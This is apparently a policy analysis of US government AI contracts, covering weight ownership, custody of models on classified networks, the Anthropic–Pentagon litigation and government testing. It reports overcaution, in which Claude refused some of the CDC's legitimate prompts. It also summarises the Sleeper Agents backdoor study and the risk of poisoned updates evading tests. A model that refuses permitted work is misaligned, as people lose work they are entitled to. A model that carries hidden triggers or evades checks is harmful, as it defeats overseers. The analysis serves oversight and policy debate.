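A clause that the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed in 2026 would go much further for civilian purchases. Under GSA's *Proposed Government AI System Terms and Conditions*, the government would own all government data and all "Custom Developments", and the clause would override any conflicting commercial terms. Custom developments would include changes to a model from training or fine-tuning, according to a legal analysis on LexBlog. A supplier could then need the contracting officer's permission to use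 its own tuned version commercially, according to another LexBlog analysis.

In the helicopter example, this clause would reverse the starting position. The government would own the tuning, and the lab would need permission to sell it. But owning the changes to a model doesn't mean owning the model. Bean Kinney's *AI Guardrails Meet Federal Contracting* advises suppliers to keep their baseline systems separate from their contract work. A lab that followed this advice could hand over an adapter but keep everything needed to run it.

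It is unclear how much of the proposal has taken effect. When GSA announced new ChatGPT pricing in September 2026, it said the agreement incorporated its AI terms "to help safeguard government data". That phrase describes data protection, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI also gave up ownership of tuned models. GSA's terms can matter to the military too, because the Pentagon's own rules on software rights do not cover software it buys through GSA's supply schedules. But GSA's terms do not automatically affect the four prototype agreements.

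### The Pentagon's conflicting aims

Officials knew about the ownership problem before they signed most of the 2025 awards. In May 2025 the Pentagon published its *Intellectual Property Guidebook for DoD Acquisition*, and in August, a month after the awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI, it added a supplement on AI. The supplement lists weights among the "model data" that determine whether the Pentagon can maintain a model, retrain it and change its behaviour. The guidebook creates no new law, as the law firm alert *DoD Releases Long Awaited Intellectual Property Guidebook for Acquisition* notes, so contracting officers still have to negotiate for each right.

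The supplement's aims are hard to achieve together. According to Trope, they include sustaining AI systems without depending on the contractor, letting outside partners modify them and transferring them to allies. They also include buying commercial technology and protecting what companies developed privately. A lab sells its best model commercially because it can keep the weights to itself. The more freedom the Pentagon gets to copy and retrain that model, the less the arrangement resembles a commercial purchase.

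Retraining is the hardest issue. Trope counts nine references to it in a fifteen-page document that never specifies who would do it. If the Pentagon or a rival contractor could retrain a model, it could train away limits that the lab had written into the contract. A lab that wants a say in how the military uses its model therefore has a reason to refuse retraining beyond protecting its trade secrets.

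Trope mainly criticizes what the Pentagon did after publishing the supplement. The supplement advises officials to explain to suppliers what rights they want and why, which depends on some trust. Within five months, the Pentagon was in an open dispute with Anthropic, and it went on to threaten and punish the company. In Trope's view, this turned a coherent strategy into a conflicted one. Labs now have reason to wonder how the Pentagon would use broader rights if they granted them.

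Lawyers who advise contractors warn that wider government rights would deter companies. IPWatchdog's *Seizing the Secret Sauce* (2026) argues that patents and copyright offer little protection for the prompts and workflows that make an AI product useful, so companies have to rely on trade secrecy. A company that has to give the government ownership of its custom work may lose that protection too. Trope predicts that many AI developers would decline to bid if the Pentagon insisted on unrestricted rights to retrain their models.

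This warning is plausible for the weights of a leading model. Each lab's 2025 award committed about $2 million, a trivial sum compared with the model's commercial value. The Pentagon also cannot easily replace a lab that refuses, because few companies make frontier models.

There is less evidence for the broader claim that demanding terms drive suppliers away. After Google declined to seek more work on Project Maven, the head of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit said that 60 companies had applied for the unit's latest AI project. Seven companies signed the wider agreements of May 2026 even after seeing the government punish Anthropic. But most of the 60 were presumably not frontier labs, and the public dispute in 2026 was about permitted uses rather than ownership. No lab is publicly known to have turned down a Pentagon contract over ownership terms.

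The Pentagon could pay for the right to keep running one frozen version of a model for two years after a contract ends, rather than for the full right to retrain and share it. It would not be allowed to inspect the model's internals or give it to the lab's competitors. The lab would keep its methods and its commercial market, and the Pentagon would have time to find a replacement. The Pentagon's 2026 rules already favour separate prices for separate software deliverables, so officials could ask each lab what this right would cost.

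## Models on classified networks: who can see, stop and renew them

The published contract documents do not make clear what the government may keep, but a model on a classified network already runs on computers that its lab may be unable to reach. Anthropic's lawsuits against the Pentagon produced the most detailed public account of how a model gets onto such a network and who controls it afterwards. The lawyers first argued over whether Anthropic could switch Claude off, and later over who would supply the next version.

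### From the lab to the analyst

Delivering a model to a classified network means copying files, which takes much less time than getting permission to use them. At two bytes per weight, a model with 100 billion weights takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Someone then has to carry the files in or send them over a one-way data link.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described how Claude reaches analysts. A cloud company hosts the model, and both that company and the Pentagon test it. During testing, Anthropic only responds to the Pentagon's feedback and requests. Once the Pentagon approves the version, analysts use it through a partner's software, such as Palantir's. Each new version goes through the same steps because Anthropic cannot patch an installed model.

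An analyst queries the model through the partner's software. The exchange stays on the network, and Anthropic cannot see it. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic has no access to the scores, and the monitor cannot block a request or change an answer. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene, so Anthropic can do more to detect and stop misuse by an ordinary business customer than by the Pentagon.

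A model copied onto a classified network keeps its training. If Anthropic has trained a version to decline certain requests, that version will still decline them there, even if no one at Anthropic knows about them.

### Who holds the weights

Models on classified networks usually run in an isolated commercial cloud, a set of data centres that a company such as Amazon or Microsoft runs for the government and does not connect to its public cloud. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that Microsoft had installed OpenAI's GPT-4 in such a cloud for US intelligence agencies. Microsoft kept the model static, so it could process the files analysts gave it but could not learn from them. Claude reached classified users in a similar way, on Amazon's cloud and through Palantir.

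In this arrangement, the cloud company physically holds the weights on machines it owns, while the government decides who may use the network and what may run on it. I would call this partial government custody, because the lab cannot delete the copy remotely but the government needs the cloud company to keep it running. The lawsuits dealt with Anthropic's access and did not settle what Amazon or Palantir could do.

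OpenAI negotiated a larger role. In its public account of the February 2026 agreement, it described a cloud-only deployment in which it runs its own safety systems, including classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers). OpenAI said it could update these classifiers and would not put its models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those aboard a drone). If the system works as described, OpenAI can still change what users experience after installation, so the evidence about Claude is a poor guide to ChatGPT.

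Google Distributed Cloud is a version of Google's cloud that customers can install on their own premises. It comes as racks of servers, and its disconnected form never needs a link to Google or the internet. Google made Gemini available on it in August 2025. The weights are then stored in the customer's building, but inside a system that Google designed. Nvidia, which makes the chips, advertises a feature that keeps data encrypted during processing, partly so that model owners can protect their models. A government could run Gemini this way without Google's daily help and still be unable to copy the weights to another machine.

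The government comes closest to full custody at Los Alamos, a nuclear weapons laboratory. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer, which the laboratory later moved to a classified network. Scientists from two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the computer. The government owns it and a contractor's employees run it, so OpenAI would need the laboratory's cooperation to remove its files. Whether the laboratory may keep using the model after the agreement ends still depends on the licence.

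### The alleged kill switch

The Pentagon's case against Anthropic began with the claim that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a war. Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, made the claim in a memorandum dated 2 March 2026. He also warned of backdoors, or hidden ways into the system, and of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

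Part of his concern came from the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to media reports that Anthropic put into the court record, the company had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of its technology in the capture. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) recounts that Michael wrote that an executive's questions had "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use of its technology.

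Anthropic answered the technical claim with a sworn declaration from Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector. He stated that deployed models are static and cannot degrade on their own, and that Anthropic cannot view the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) adds that the company cannot operate any monitoring systems around the deployed model. Anthropic can influence how the model behaves for the Pentagon only before deployment.

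Ramasamy works for Anthropic, which faced a charge of sabotage and had an obvious reason to play down its powers. But the Pentagon controls its own networks and was well placed to show that a remote connection existed, and it offered no such evidence. Its argument also changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern". In August the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic has no backdoor access to Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it.

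Anthropic had contractual limits on use but no technical means of enforcing them. Michael said the company's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of their red lines. If an officer had skipped the call, Anthropic might have had a claim for breach of contract, but it could not have stopped the model from answering and might never have found out.

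Hegseth also ordered Anthropic to keep serving the military for up to six months after he labelled it a security risk. Anthropic argued that nobody would do this with a supplier they suspected of planning sabotage. The order makes more sense if officials trusted the copies of Claude they already had but worried about later ones, though it may equally reflect how hard Claude was to replace.

### "Trapped in amber"

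At oral argument in the parallel case in Washington in May 2026, Judge Gregory Katsas told Anthropic's lawyer to forget about a real-time kill switch, because the Pentagon would still have an unpredictable model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). He also saw little difference between the current version and the one the Pentagon would need three months later, since AI would be "totally different" by then.

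In September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in a majority opinion written by Katsas. Anthropic had again denied having a kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

The statute in that case covers suppliers who "manipulate" a product. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, explains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. On this reading, Anthropic could be a risk because of how it openly trains its models, even if it would never sabotage one.

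The two courts were applying different laws, and their accounts of the technology are compatible. Suppose the Pentagon installs a version of Claude in January and Anthropic finishes a better one in July. From January to July, Anthropic cannot interfere with the installed copy, as the California court found. In July the Pentagon has to choose between the old version, whose faults its staff know, and a new one with whatever refusals Anthropic has trained into it. Anthropic cannot force the change, but it has the power the D.C. Circuit described, to decide what the new version is like and whether to offer it.

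A lab's threat to withhold the next version gives it more power over the Pentagon as the installed copy ages. Losing that version would hardly matter to the Pentagon the day after an installation, but could do it serious harm two years later.

A new version could also have worse problems than unwelcome refusals. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" an update, meaning train it to misbehave in ways that tests would miss. This is technically possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024), many of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour, and an evaluator who never tested the model with 2024 in the prompt could have approved it.

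The experiment shows what a lab could do, but the California court found no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would do it. The court also noted that many defence technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas in the majority, called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her description also fits ChatGPT and Gemini. If the Pentagon replaces Claude with ChatGPT, it will depend on OpenAI instead of Anthropic to train the next version.

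The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, said the main difference was trust and told the judges there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" from Anthropic. That is a reasonable ground for preferring a supplier that has accepted "any lawful use" terms, since such a supplier has less reason to withhold a version over a policy disagreement. The preference helps less if the supplier later changes its mind, gets into financial trouble or decides that its newest model is too dangerous to deliver.

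### How far a frozen copy falls behind

The strength of the amber argument depends on how fast models improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many standard tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

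If the government installs a copy that is already *d* months behind the best public model and keeps it unchanged for *m* months, the gap at Epoch's rate is 14 × (*m* + *d*) / 12 points.

| Months since installation | Gap if the copy was the best public model when installed | Gap if it was already six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 points | 14 points |
| 12 | 14 points | 21 points |
| 24 | 28 points | 35 points |

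Anthropic's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was for two years. A copy of a model that wasn't updated in that time would fall 28 points behind, 1.4 times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

These figures assume that progress continues at the same rate and that nobody improves the copy. If progress sped up to 20 points a year, the two-year gap would be 40 points. Fine-tuning or better software around the model could narrow the gap for particular jobs. The calculation also compares the copy with the best model anyone has released, which may not come from the government's supplier.

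A gap in points matters much more for some tasks than for others. The index rests on a statistical model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the task's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. If a frozen model has a capability of 150, a new one has 178, and *a* is set at 0.1 for illustration, then on a task of difficulty 110 the frozen model succeeds 98 per cent of the time and the new one 99.9 per cent. On a task of difficulty 170, they succeed 12 and 69 per cent of the time respectively.

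A frozen model can probably keep doing many office tasks, such as summarising reports, translating routine messages, extracting names and dates from documents and answering questions about a maintenance manual. It has no training data on later events, but the surrounding software can put current documents into the prompt. Leaving the model unchanged also lets staff learn its typical mistakes, and nobody has to repeat the tests.

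Long projects that the model does alone are harder, since one bad step can ruin the rest. Contests with an adversary are harder still, because the difficulty rises over time. A two-year-old model can find flaws in military software as well as it ever did, but an attacker with a newer model may find the ones it misses.

### How quickly the next version arrives

In the January 2026 AI strategy, Hegseth directed the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release. At Epoch's rate, a one-month delay amounts to only about 1.2 points.

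Earlier delays were much longer. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 14 months before Bloomberg reported its arrival in Microsoft's isolated cloud. Palantir and Amazon announced access to the Claude 3.5 models for defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, about five months after the first of those models came out. At the current rate of progress, a 14-month delay would leave a model about 16 points behind on arrival, and a five-month delay would leave it about six points behind. Two cases are too few to establish a trend, and an announcement may come well before most analysts can use the model.

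The Pentagon also has to decide how often to replace a copy. If it installs a month-old version every six months, its model will be between one and eight points behind, and about five on average. If it installs one every two years, the average gap is about 15 points and the largest is 29. Frequent replacement keeps the model closer to the frontier, but it requires more rounds of testing and approval. It also makes the government more dependent on the lab, because the Pentagon needs the lab's cooperation every six months instead of every two years.

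Government users sometimes get a model before the public does. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that it would deploy its new Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials at several agencies before anyone outside the company could use the model, and it later gave government partners access. According to news reports in the California court's record, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, were starting to deploy it. The Pentagon was defending its exclusion of Anthropic in court at the time.

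The labs may have still stronger models that no outside customer can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Epoch's trend covers only released models, so the gap between a government's copy and a lab's best model may be larger than the table suggests. If a lab's internal model were six months ahead of the public trend, the two-year gap would be 35 points rather than 28. Hegseth's 30-day target would not reduce this extra gap, because the 30 days start only when a lab releases the model.

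## Government versions of the models: who trains and tests them

The model installed on a classified network may differ from the public version. The installed copy stays fixed, so the government keeps whatever the lab trained into it until the next version arrives. It therefore matters who makes the government versions and whether officials can find out what they have received.

### What a lab can change for government users

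A lab can train a government version differently, which changes the weights and can make the model refuse less often. It can also change the filters around the model while leaving the weights the same. The usage policy sets out what the customer has agreed not to do, and the security approval determines what information the customer may put into the system, but neither affects the model's answers.

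Suppose an intelligence analyst wants a summary of a foreign document marked secret. The public model might refuse because its training discourages handling leaked secrets. The lab could retrain the model, but a filter might still block the answer and the usage policy might still forbid the work. The analyst also couldn't legally paste the document into a system not approved for secret data.

Anthropic said in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that it built the models on feedback from government customers. It said they "refuse less when engaging with classified information" than the public Claude and are better at reading intelligence documents, at certain languages and at interpreting cybersecurity data. It also said they had gone through the same safety testing as its other models. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run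 in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit, refers to a "custom fine-tuned version of Claude developed for classified networks". According to the complaint, Claude Gov is less likely to refuse requests on subjects including military operations and threat analysis. Anthropic has published refusal rates for its public models but not for Claude Gov, so the size of the difference is unknown. The usage policy was also looser. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, by January 2026, the terms for the Pentagon's partner platforms permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

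OpenAI's first product for agencies, ChatGPT Gov, was closer to the public model. It is a customised ChatGPT that agencies can run in Microsoft's government cloud, with administrative controls to help them follow cybersecurity rules, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). For classified networks, OpenAI said it would not supply "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. It said other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. OpenAI did not name those labs, but the description partly fits Claude Gov, whose monitor cannot block a request. The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March that OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract, so outsiders cannot check what it says about its own models.

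Google sells Gemini for Government as a package of its commercial models and office tools. But Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that under the classified-use deal of April 2026, Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, while OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its own. The Jerusalem Post, citing the same original report, says Google must help adjust both settings and filters. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, called the terms "shameful" in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

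Google can quickly change a filter and change it back, but it would have to retrain Gemini to remove a refusal that comes from the weights. The reports do not establish that Google agreed to retrain it, so the Pentagon may have a say over the filters but not the model itself.

In July 2025, Dawn reported that xAI had launched Grok for Government, a suite of products that includes Grok 4, then the company's public flagship. That summer, OpenAI and xAI both advertised custom models for national security customers, but neither explained how it would train them.

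| Product | Training | Refusals and filters | Monitoring | Usage terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Gov | Separately tuned by Anthropic | Trained to refuse less | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Looser than the public policy, with two bans kept |
| OpenAI's models on classified networks | Unclear | OpenAI runs the filters | OpenAI's classifiers and cleared staff | All lawful purposes, with OpenAI's stated red lines |
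| Gemini for Government | Apparently the public models | Google adjusts filters on request for classified work | No public account | Any lawful government purpose |
| Grok for Government | Includes the public Grok 4; custom models on offer | No public account | No public account | Lawful operational use |

Security approval no longer distinguishes the suppliers much. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that by May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's owner SpaceX, had approval for networks at Impact Level 6 and Level 7, a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The approval covers only where a model may run, so an approved model can still refuse many of an analyst's questions.

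### The CDC's refused prompts

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, ran into this problem in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. The court's order does not describe the prompts. But the CDC studies dangerous pathogens, and labs train their public models to be cautious about anything that could help someone make a biological weapon, so it would not be surprising if Claude had refused to help with legitimate disease research.

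Anthropic worked with the government and outside partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission, which took some time. In an email exchange with the Pentagon that began that December, Anthropic described the issue as "now almost resolved".

Government lawyers brought up the incident repeatedly in their case against Anthropic. The court gave it little weight because nothing in the record suggested that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The incident is very weak evidence of sabotage. It is better evidence of dependence on the supplier, because the CDC had a lawful need but could not remove the refusals itself and had to wait for the supplier to do it.

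### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Pentagon seems to have wanted to deal with refusals in advance. The Intercept obtained contract papers that included a version of OpenAI's agreement numbered P00003. This version defined "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that OpenAI designed for national security uses and that "have minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version with the same number.

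OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the Pentagon had proposed the phrase in an early draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". His denial is narrower than OpenAI's because it doesn't cover earlier contracts.

The government's account of the document changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed this document as the signed version, then disavowed it. None of the papers The Intercept received were marked as drafts. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there had been "stray voltage or wires crossing" and promised a full explanation, but then stopped replying.

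A clerical mistake is quite possible. Agencies can release the wrong files, and two parties can revise a draft without changing its number. But the mistake would have to have got past both the freedom-of-information officers who cleared the paper and the lawyer who confirmed it. It would also have to explain a second document with similar language, which OpenAI and the Pentagon also call a draft. The Pentagon could settle most of the matter by releasing the text that OpenAI accepted on 6 February and the redacted passage on mission models in the agreement of 27 February.

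Even the disputed wording is hard to interpret, because a refusal rate depends on the questions and the document doesn't specify which ones. Suppose a model declines 20 of 1,000 ordinary questions from intelligence analysts, a rate of 2 per cent. If testers add 100 requests for plainly unlawful surveillance and the model declines them all, its rate rises to 120 in 1,100, or about 11 per cent, though the model has not changed. A contract that required a minimal rate on the first set would make the model more useful, but the same requirement on the second set would push OpenAI to train away refusals that it has publicly promised to keep.

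Heidy Khlaaf thinks the phrase likely means "little or no safeguards". She is a former OpenAI safety engineer and now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. The wording could also describe something like Claude Gov, which refuses less but still has safety training. The Pentagon had a practical reason to ask for some change, because the consumer version of ChatGPT declines to help prioritise targets for drone strikes.

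### Who can retrain a model

For now, the labs do the retraining. Anthropic tuned Claude Gov, and the deliverable in OpenAI's contract was refinement of its own models. Government customers supplied feedback and requirements. The court record and the published contract papers contain no example of officials retraining a leading lab's closed model.

To tune a lab's model on classified reports, the government would need the lab's permission, the lab's training software and people who know how to teach a model new material without damaging what it already does well. Such people are harder to hire than chips are to buy. Computing power is a smaller obstacle. By the rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, tuning a model with 100 billion weights on a billion tokens of reports, or roughly 750 million words, takes about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. That is one ten-thousandth of the computation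 needed to train the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens.

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning secure facilities where AI companies could train models on classified data. The training would use a copy of the model in a data centre approved for classified projects, according to the excerpt in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Pentagon would still own the data, but company staff with security clearances might see it in rare cases.

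Until then, models could read classified documents but had not been trained on them, The Decoder explained. An analyst could put a surveillance report into a prompt, and the model would use it only for that answer. Training on the report would put some of its content into the model's weights. Engadget, in *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*, suggested that such a model could give more detailed answers about a situation by drawing on similar past ones that were never made public.

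A model trained on classified documents could also reveal secrets, because models sometimes reproduce pieces of their training text. A colonel cleared for one programme might get an answer that contains secrets from another. A document store can check each reader's clearance before opening a file, but there is no equivalent check for individual facts in a model's weights. The Pentagon would probably need to use separate models for groups with different clearances or leave its most sensitive material out of the training data.

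The Pentagon planned to begin with unclassified data to see how well the models performed. It did not comment on the report, and it has not announced a finished model from the programme.

If the plan goes ahead, the Pentagon will gain a more useful model and probably become more dependent on the lab that made it. Each new model will need its own tuning, but the cleaned-up data, the secure data centre and the experience of running it would carry over to later models, including those from other labs. Government would keep more of that experience if its own staff did the training than if they only provided security while the companies' engineers did it.

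### What the government can test

Officials can check how a model behaves even if they cannot train it. When the Pentagon and the cloud company test a new version of Claude, they give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with those from other models and people. Anthropic does not run these tests, so the government already has some independence from its supplier in testing.

This kind of testing works well for choosing between models. If Gemini finds 90 of 100 known faults in a set of maintenance records and Grok finds 70, the buyer can compare them on that task without understanding how either works. Testers can measure refusals the same way, and doing so might have revealed the CDC's problem before staff found it.

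Rare failures are much harder to find. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of all prompts, its chance of passing *n* randomly chosen tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *p* is roughly 3/*n*, so a model that passes 1,000 tests without a mistake could still be failing on about 0.3 per cent of prompts. At that failure rate, 10 million prompts would produce 30,000 failures, and users of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal wrote tens of millions of prompts in five months.

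The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the work, which may not be true. A model with a hidden trigger, like those in *Sleeper Agents*, could pass every test. Anthropic's complaint describes a more ordinary problem, that model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

A tester with a model's weights can read every number in them but cannot yet generally predict from them how the model will act in a new situation. In the Anthropic lawsuits, "black box" referred to this limit, which also applies to the models that replace Claude.

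The gap matters most where the labs have done no testing either. Anthropic says it never trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. OpenAI's contract cites a directive that requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" before the Pentagon uses AI in autonomous weapons, so the military would have to establish for itself that a model was reliable enough. The Pentagon also signed one of the May 2026 agreements with Reflection AI, which had not publicly released a model by July, so officials could not start from outside researchers' results.

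Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Pentagon that month what tests it uses to compare models for a particular use, and how it validates AI-generated targeting information. Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details of its testing and had offered usage figures as evidence of success. Usage figures don't measure whether the tools' answers are right.

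The Pentagon's AI office, which would do this work, has had personnel and procurement problems, according to an article on George Washington University's national security media site. It is now part of the directorate run by Emil Michael, who led the negotiations with Anthropic. Its new priority, according to the same article, is to build closer relationships with the big AI companies so that it can deliver tools quickly, which gives it some reason to prefer tests that models pass.

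The usual check on such pressure is the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a separate office that examines whether weapons work before the military buys them in quantity. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The office covers every major weapon programme, so it has to divide its time between AI and other systems such as missiles and ships.

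On the civilian side, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in August 2024 to give it early access to their models. The arrangement is voluntary, so the centre could not examine a model that a lab chose to withhold, even with more testers.

Government testers have the advantage over the labs of being able to use secret knowledge. In 2024 Anthropic worked with the Department of Energy, which is responsible for nuclear weapons, to evaluate a model in a top secret environment. Lab staff would struggle to judge whether a model had revealed weapons design secrets that they were not allowed to know.

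*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes an October proposal by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, to give the Pentagon more information about contractors' AI models. Large AI contractors would have to report who can access their model weights, when their models have evaded safeguards, and any autonomous actions nobody asked for. They would have 72 hours to report a theft of weights and seven days to report a serious flaw.

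The bill covers companies with Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million. This threshold may be a problem because all four 2025 awards would meet it if measured by their ceilings, but none would if measured by the money committed under them, about $2 million each.

### What the labs and the Pentagon tell each other

The 2025 agreements already contain a milder arrangement, an "information sharing" provision under which the labs and the Pentagon exchange briefings and test data. The Pentagon may also share its plans for adopting AI, and the labs comment on its AI strategy. Google was to report on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on responsible use. Some of these briefings would be classified.

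The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of their upcoming models. The contracts' rationale, quoted by The Intercept, is that frontier labs have a clear view of the next wave of the technology and can help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". This has some merit, because a lab may have used a model internally for months before anyone in government sees it. An official who hears before the release that a model is getting good at breaking into networks can start fixing them earlier.

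Khlaaf objects that the labs are judging their own products. She told The Intercept that the forecasts published so far offer little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She also questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic were fit to help design guardrails after both disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' networks during tests. The AI Now Institute has promoted her call for independent assessment.

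The labs have a conflict of interest, because a lab that warns of an arms race is also giving the Pentagon a reason to buy AI. Having forecasts from four labs helps a little, since officials can compare them, but all four labs benefit if the Pentagon spends more on AI. Independent assessors would still need access to unreleased models, which only the labs can provide, so the Pentagon needs both the labs' forecasts and someone able to check them.

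The labs' warnings do not always serve their commercial interests, though. Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and Amodei said the company based its proposed limits on knowledge of the models' "edge cases, and failure modes". Anthropic lost business by insisting on those limits. Another lab with doubts about its model might now state them less forcefully, which would make the forecasts the Pentagon has contracted for less useful.

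Both sides learn from each other under the provision, but what the companies learn will probably stay useful longer. Officials' knowledge of a particular model becomes less valuable when the next one arrives. A lab can use what it learns about military problems in every later product, and knowing the Pentagon's plans in advance helps it compete for the next contract. The topics listed for the labs' briefings include performance, applications and trends, but not how to train a frontier model, so the government may become a much better-informed customer but won't learn to build a successor.

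If the Pentagon gives a lab its test questions and answers, the lab can tune its model on them, and a high score may then show only that the model has seen the test. Officials could avoid this by sharing some of the questions and keeping the rest on a government computer. They could then use the withheld questions to test any supplier's model, including one from a lab that had stopped cooperating.

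## Who decides what the models may be used for

A lab that doubts its model is fit for a task can warn the customer or forbid the task in the contract. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to give up two such bans, and the Pentagon responded by trying to cut the company out of its supply chain. The other big labs accepted broader terms. The dispute shows how much control a supplier has over a model the military already uses, and how much the government gains by removing that control.

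### How a usage policy binds the military

A lab can easily enforce a customer's promise to follow its usage policy when it runs the model itself. If Anthropic catches someone using the commercial version of Claude to write malware, it can close the account without going to court.

On a classified network, the lab can rely only on the government's promise to follow its usage policy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called Anthropic's policy for Pentagon work "a purely contractual limit", since Anthropic cannot see how the military uses Claude and has no technical means of stopping it. Training still makes the model decline some requests, but many forbidden uses look innocent in a prompt. For example, an analyst might give Claude a table of phone locations and ask which phones were often close together. The table would look much the same whether the analyst was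 looking for foreign spies or tracking American protesters.

The promise was also indirect. Anthropic's July 2025 award was an agreement with the Pentagon itself, but the military reached Claude Gov through partners' platforms, and the partners, not the military, agreed to the usage policy. A subcontractor on a federal contract generally cannot sue the government for breach. If an officer had broken the policy, Anthropic would probably have had to raise it with a partner such as Palantir, which had a large business with the Pentagon to protect.

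Anthropic would also have had to find out how Claude had been used. It could not independently check Claude's role in the Venezuela operation, and had asked Palantir about it.

A contractual limit like this can still affect what people do. Military lawyers read contracts, partners want to avoid breaching them, and a lab that learns of a violation can refuse to supply the next version. So the Pentagon had practical reasons to want the limits removed, even though Anthropic could not enforce them.

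### "Any lawful use"

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon said Anthropic would first have to remove every usage restriction and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Hegseth made this demand general policy in his strategy of 9 January 2026. Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

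The Constitution, surveillance statutes, the law of war and the Pentagon's own directives still apply under the clause. But while a supplier can set rules stricter than the law in a usage policy, under the clause government lawyers decide what the law permits, often in secret, and the supplier has no say.

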